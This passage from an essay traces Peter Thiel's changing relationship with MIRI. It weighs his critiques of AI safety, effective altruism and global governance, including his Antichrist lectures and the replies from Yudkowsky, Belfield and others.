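Thiel kept giving to the institute after he had invested in DeepMind, which was plainly trying to build AGI. This also makes it harder to believe that he was paying the institute to build AGI. It suggests that he valued something else about the institute, perhaps the safety research, the people or the chance to hear about new ideas early.

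The arrival of new donors is a better explanation. In 2007 Thiel had justified his support by the lack of other funders, and that reason was getting weaker. Around January 2014 Jed McCaleb, the creator of the payment network Ripple, gave the institute $500,000 in the cryptocurrency XRP, twice what the Thiel Foundation gave that year. In January 2015 AI researchers and safety advocates met in Puerto Rico for a conference that Soares later called the "turning point", when leading academics began to focus on the risks of AI. Thiel's reason still had some force, however, because Open Philanthropy's first grant did not arrive until August 2016, so there was no obvious replacement when the foundation stopped giving.

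The foundation's interests had also changed. When Parloff interviewed Thiel for *Fortune* in 2014, Breakout Labs had funded 19 startups in about two years, and it excluded information technology companies. Thiel told him that a good cause should do some good in itself and also help to "draw awareness to a broader set of issues". For Breakout Labs, the broader issue was technological stagnation. The institute had been useful in this way while it ran a yearly public conference. After 2013 it was a small group of mathematicians who had deliberately cut back on publicity, and they worked in the one field where Thiel thought progress was already fast. It would also not have been unusual for Thiel to lose interest in the institute. Parloff noticed that he spoke "almost in the past tense" of seasteading, another of his early causes, because it had proved "quite hard to do".

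This shift cannot have ruled out grants to MIRI altogether, since the foundation made one the year Parloff's article appeared. But it suggests that the foundation may never have decided to break with the institute. The foundation funded many causes, and if it considered MIRI afresh each year, the support could have ended simply because nobody argued for another grant.

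## Thiel's criticism of AI safety and effective altruism, and the replies

Thiel was once fairly close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time and has spent much of both on reducing the risk from AI. He spoke at the first EA summit in 2013, according to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a post on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded. For many years he also funded Leverage Research, which helped to run the early summits. By late 2022 he was publicly attacking the same circle. His main arguments against AI safety appear in the Stanford and Oxford speeches in which he also recalled how the institute had changed.

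### "Death with dignity"

At Stanford, Thiel read aloud part of "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", which Yudkowsky had posted on April 1, 2022. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem (making an AI's goals match what people want) and should try to die with slightly more dignity. Thiel compared this to handing out Kool-Aid at the People's Temple, the cult whose members died in a mass poisoning in 1978. His more serious complaint was that nobody could ever know that a superhuman AI was aligned, and that people in the field had avoided this problem for 20 years before giving up.

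Yudkowsky's pessimism was sincere, but he was not telling anyone to give up. Near the end of the post, an imaginary reader asks whether it is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if things became that desperate. He had been almost as gloomy in conversations that MIRI published in late 2021, so the April 1 date looks more like a way to soften the message than a sign that he did not believe it.

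His advice rests on a definition. If *p* is humanity's chance of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and a project that moves the odds from *o*₁ to *o*₂ earns

log₂(*o*₂/*o*₁)

units of dignity. Doubling the odds earns one unit whether they start at one in a million or one in four. Someone who expects to lose therefore has as much reason to work as someone who expects to win. Another of the imaginary questions is whether dying with dignity means accepting death instead of fighting a hopeless battle, and Yudkowsky dismisses the idea because acceptance would do nothing for the odds.

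Thiel was right that the institute's best-known thinker had become very pessimistic, but he gave no reason to think the pessimism was mistaken. *Peter Thiel's speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation*, a LessWrong post about the later version of the speech, also complains that Thiel presented no argument about AI risk itself and did not refer to anyone else's. If, as Thiel remarked, nobody could know whether a superhuman AI was aligned, that would be a good reason not to build one.

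### Bostrom and the risk of tyranny

Thiel's argument about tyranny is stronger. In both speeches he used Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" as his example. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had been easy to make at home.

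According to Thiel, Bostrom says that people need to do four things to make the world safe:

1. restrict technological development;
2. make sure there is no large population with the usual human range of motives;
3. establish extremely effective preventive policing;
4. establish effective global governance.

In the Stanford version, Thiel quotes the four items almost word for word, so the LessWrong post's charge that he "grossly misquoted" the paper is too harsh for that version. But he changed the list's purpose. Bostrom offers the items as theoretical possibilities for stabilising a vulnerable world, and sees only limited promise in the first two. He takes policing and global governance more seriously, and describes a surveillance system in which everyone wears a tracking device. He also warns that such powers could serve a despot, and he does not claim that the hypothesis is true. He sets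 out what safety would require if a black ball exists, and treats this as a reason for such controls that other reasons might outweigh.

Thiel's main point still holds after the correction. In an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, he said he would add "a totalitarian one-world government" to the usual list of existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. He considered it as big a risk as nuclear war, engineered viruses or AI weapons. A bad national government can lose a war or fall behind its neighbours, but a world government would have none, so Thiel thinks nobody could reverse it. He also complained that people who worry about existential risk usually worry about only one.

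A simple inequality shows what the two sides would have to settle. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe without global controls, *b* the chance with them, *t* the chance that the controls turn into permanent tyranny, and *w* how bad that would be compared with the catastrophe. Roughly speaking, the controls are worth having if

*a* − *b* > *wt*.

Thiel puts *w* at about one, so controls that cut the risk from 20% to 5% would be worth having as long as the chance of tyranny was below 15%. He offers no figure for *a* or *t*, and told the Hoover Institution that such risks are hard to measure. Yudkowsky thinks *a* is close to one if anybody builds a superhuman AI with current methods, in which case controls could be worth having even if they carried a lot of political risk. A critic of world government could also question *b*. A world state might not reduce the danger much, because it would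 want powerful weapons to protect its own position and there would be nobody to correct its mistakes.

The fullest reply to the Oxford speech is *There's no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world* (Belfield, 2023), published in Vox in March 2023. Haydn Belfield, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, writes that Thiel is wrong to see slowing down as the field's only answer. Researchers also favour "differential technology development", which means speeding up safe or defensive technology relative to the dangerous kind. Belfield's examples include faster vaccine production and research on understanding AI systems. He also wants ordinary regulation, such as safety tests for high-risk AI, and international agreements like the nuclear arms treaties. His centre studies nuclear weapons, biology, climate and AI together, so Thiel's complaint about people who worry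 about a single risk does not apply to it.

None of Belfield's measures requires a world state, which is a good answer to Thiel's claim about where the field is heading. It is a weaker answer to Bostrom's hard case, in which a few people with modest equipment could kill millions, because an arms treaty between governments would not stop them. Belfield also mentions Thiel's 193-acre refuge in New Zealand, which may be relevant to judging Thiel but not to whether global controls are dangerous.

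### Fear and stagnation

Thiel also thinks fear of technology has already done great damage. He told the Hoover Institution that there are probably 100 times as many people with PhDs as in 1924, so even if science is advancing as fast as it did then, the average PhD is 99% less productive. He listed several possible causes, including overregulation, poor schools and the exhaustion of easy discoveries, but emphasized fear. After 1945, he argued, people came to see science as a trap humanity was building for itself, and going slowly seemed better than "racing towards Armageddon".

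His best example is nuclear power, which he discussed with the comedian and podcaster Joe Rogan in August 2024. Thiel blames its decline on India's first nuclear test, in 1974, rather than on the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, as most people do. The test showed how easily a country could turn civilian nuclear technology into a bomb. After that, he said, the choices were a double standard, under which only some countries could have reactors, or a world government to supervise everyone, and the compromise was to regulate new plants until they were too expensive to build.

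Belfield, who spends much of his time urging technologists to think about the harm their work might do, writes that he doesn't usually find them too fearful. He thinks dual-use technologies, which can help or harm, are already advancing faster than people can manage. The progress of AI supports his view, since it has been very fast despite more than two decades of warnings. Thiel also doubts that the slowdown was all bad. He told Rogan that in a world with faster progress in weapons and reactors, "maybe we wouldn't be sitting here". If that is right, the fear Thiel complains about may have saved a great many lives.

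### "Winning the arguments"

Thiel was more generous to his opponents when talking to Rogan than in his speeches. He said he did not like the effective altruists or the "luddites", but added, "I think this time around they are winning the arguments". He thought Silicon Valley was doing a poor job of persuading people that AI would be good for them. If the best story it could tell ended with humans going to the glue factory like old horses, he said, "that probably makes me want to become a luddite too".

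By "winning" he mostly meant winning over the public, since he presented the remark as his reading of the cultural mood and then predicted that governments would regulate or outlaw AI. Two months later he came closer to agreeing with the effective altruists. Scoring the Silicon Valley debate for the Hoover Institution, he again said they were winning, and summarised their case as a warning about "dangerous corner cases" that call for care. He gave the example of drones, which armies have a reason to make autonomous because an enemy can jam the link to a human pilot. He saw "a logic" to such worries.

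Thiel had already warned in private that these ideas were gaining ground. According to Hagey's biography of Altman, Thiel told Altman at a party in Los Angeles in mid-November 2023 that Yudkowsky had "programmed" half the people at OpenAI to believe in AI doom. Within days OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned in less than a week. Some of the directors had ties to EA, but the board's stated reason was that Altman had not been candid with it, so despite the timing, the episode is weak evidence for Thiel's view of Yudkowsky's influence.

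### The Antichrist argument

Thiel also puts his fear of world government in religious terms, as he was already doing in the Stanford speech of 2022. In Christian tradition the Antichrist is a tyrant who rules the world shortly before it ends. Thiel told the Hoover Institution that one can take such prophecies seriously "without taking it completely literally", and following Girard he reads them as predictions of what people will do to each other with ever more powerful technology. His argument goes roughly like this:

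1. Nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and perhaps AI could destroy the world, which the Bible calls Armageddon.
2. People who fear this will want to restrict the technology, and a restriction works only if it applies everywhere.
3. Only a world state with real power could enforce it everywhere.
4. Someone who wants to rule the world can therefore win power by promising safety. Thiel often cites St Paul's warning that people will be saying "peace and safety" when destruction comes.
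5. People who spread the fear help the tyrant, even if they mean well.

Thiel does not think the dangers are imaginary. He wants "some narrow path" that avoids both Armageddon and the Antichrist. He uses the apostle Paul's term *katechon* for whatever holds back chaos in the meantime. His examples are the better parts of the Roman Empire and the Austrian statesman Metternich. He says less about what the *katechon* would be for AI.

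The step from worldwide limits to a world state is the weakest. Thiel's own account of nuclear power counts against it, because fear of the bomb led to expensive reactors and an unequal system of treaties, but not to a world government. The last step, that a tyrant could exploit warnings, does not show that people should stop giving them, because a tyrant could exploit a true warning as easily as a false one.

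In September and October 2025 Thiel gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco, and recordings soon reached the press. The Week's *Religion* quotes him as saying that the modern Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone "like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. He also described opponents of technology as "legionnaires of the Antichrist", which suggests they are the Antichrist's helpers more than the Antichrist himself.

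Thiel's two essays with Sam Wolfe for First Things, a conservative religious journal, are less direct. One of them, *Voyages to the End of the World* (November 2025), traces the Antichrist through four works of fiction. Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626) describes an island run by scientists, and Thiel and Wolfe read its hidden ruler as the Antichrist, who will conquer the world with technology. In Alan Moore's comic *Watchmen* (1986–87), the would-be ruler is a billionaire who relies on fear. He fakes an alien invasion, killing millions of people in New York, and frightens the Americans and Soviets into forming a world government. Thiel and Wolfe write that a Christian answers "Neither" to the question "Antichrist or Armageddon?" and prays for new miracles and new technologies.

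*Watchmen* illustrates the fourth step well, but the threat in it is a hoax, so it cannot help settle the argument over AI, which is about whether the threat is real.

The second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, came out in First Things in July 2026. Thiel and Wolfe argue that Pope Benedict XVI privately believed he was living in the end times and saw the liberal theologian Hans Küng as a type of Antichrist. They mention AI only once, in a list of dangers that young people fear, and do not mention AI safety researchers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, attributes the claim about legionnaires to this essay, but the claim comes from the San Francisco lectures.

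### Is "Luddite" the right word for Yudkowsky and MIRI?

Yudkowsky's writing is the best answer to the claim that he wants to stop all science. In a March 2023 article for *Time*, he called for a worldwide end to large AI training runs, but said that if he could write the laws freely, he might make an exception for AI built solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. He objects to a particular kind of machine because he expects it to kill everyone, though he used to be one of its strongest supporters.

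Thiel's criticism about global control is better supported. In the *Time* article Yudkowsky said that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. In January 2024 MIRI made policy its first priority, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. That May, its stated communications goal was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in the same month as Thiel's first San Francisco lecture.

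When Thiel called MIRI Luddite in 2022, it had not yet adopted this programme, but it now openly asks for the sort of worldwide restriction that he fears. Still, a treaty between governments, even one backed by force, is not a single world state. MIRI also says it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human AI. It wants people to wait until they know how to build it safely, so it does not oppose technology as such.

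### Pope Leo and the race with China

Thiel took his lectures to Rome in March 2026, speaking on four nights to an invited audience in a palace near the Vatican. The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site, reports that Catholic universities hurried to distance themselves and that the Vatican's newspaper called Thiel "an agent of chaos". The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel's Antichrist Circus Smacked Down in Rome* reports that Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised Popes Francis and Leo, wrote an essay asking whether Thiel should be burned at the stake. Thiel says in his second essay that the charge was heresy against the liberal consensus.

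In May Pope Leo XIV, who has called for AI regulation, published *Magnifica Humanitas*, a book-length teaching on protecting human beings in the age of AI. Walters (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel in Aspen* that Thiel responded at the Aspen Ideas Festival on June 30 by accusing Leo of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent". Thiel argued that American policymakers might listen to the pope while China's leaders would not, so the teaching would slow only the American side in the race. The theologian Massimo Faggioli told the National Catholic Reporter that this was the mentality of a country at war, in which anyone "not working with us is working for the enemy". Daniel Rober, who chairs Catholic studies at Sacred Heart University, thought the remarks were "designed more to provoke than engage".

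Thiel had himself supplied a better answer to the race argument. When Rogan said in 2024 that China would push ahead with AI at full speed, Thiel replied that the Communist Party was fanatical about keeping control and might restrain AI in ways Silicon Valley would not. He suggested that China might not even be in the race, "and so maybe it could still be stopped". He called this speculative and was not sure he believed it. But if it is even half right, the pope's advice would help Beijing much less than Thiel said in Aspen.

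### Thiel's interests, and a sympathetic reading

Lichtenberg makes the most common charge against the theory, that Thiel's Antichrist looks just like the people who want to regulate Thiel. Thiel co-founded Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells surveillance software to governments, and has backed many AI companies. Lichtenberg accepts that the theology may be sincere but thinks it shuts down debate, because nobody can discuss a regulation in good faith with people they believe serve the Antichrist.

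Thiel's conflict of interest is a good reason to check his claims carefully, but it does not show that he made up the theory to protect his investments. He was already warning about a totalitarian world state in his 2007 interview with *Reason*, when he was one of the institute's largest donors. His company Palantir is a more awkward problem for the theory, because a world tyrant would need to watch everybody and would want the kind of software it sells.

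Some readers are more sympathetic to the warning. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, the investor Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, urges people to listen because of Thiel's record, citing his early bets on Facebook and Donald Trump. But a good record in investing is weak evidence for a claim about the end of the world. The Washington Stand makes a better case. Its writer sees hazards in Thiel's theology but thinks his central question is urgent: whether a tyrant might arrive as "a comforting administrator" who promises protection from AI, war and climate disaster. A secular reader can share that concern, since governments often keep emergency powers after the emergency ends. Anyone who proposes a worldwide halt to AI should explain who would enforce it and what would stop them from abusing the power.

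### Since the summer of 2026

Thiel has grown harsher as the leaders of AI companies have moved towards the position he attacks. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down the development of AI's abilities so that safety work could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported the call. Thiel was then starting another series of Antichrist lectures, held on four Monday evenings in Nashville. Motycka, in *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*, complains that after about six hours Thiel had still not delivered what he promised.

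Politico obtained recordings of two of the lectures. Thiel accused Barack Obama and the pope of using the unpopularity of AI to make themselves popular, as Tuddenham (2026) recounts in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*. He also said EA "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". But he still predicts disaster himself, and later in October Buchanan (2026) reported a new warning from him in *Vance's Billionaire Mentor Predicts We Are 'Sleepwalking Into Armageddon'*.

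Thiel's remark about brainwashing repeats what he told Altman in 2023. It gives the effective altruists less credit than he did in 2024, when he said they were winning the arguments. His opponents now include people who are spending billions of dollars to build more powerful AI, and they are hard to describe as Luddites. Altman, whom Thiel had warned about Yudkowsky's influence, is among those who now want to go slower.
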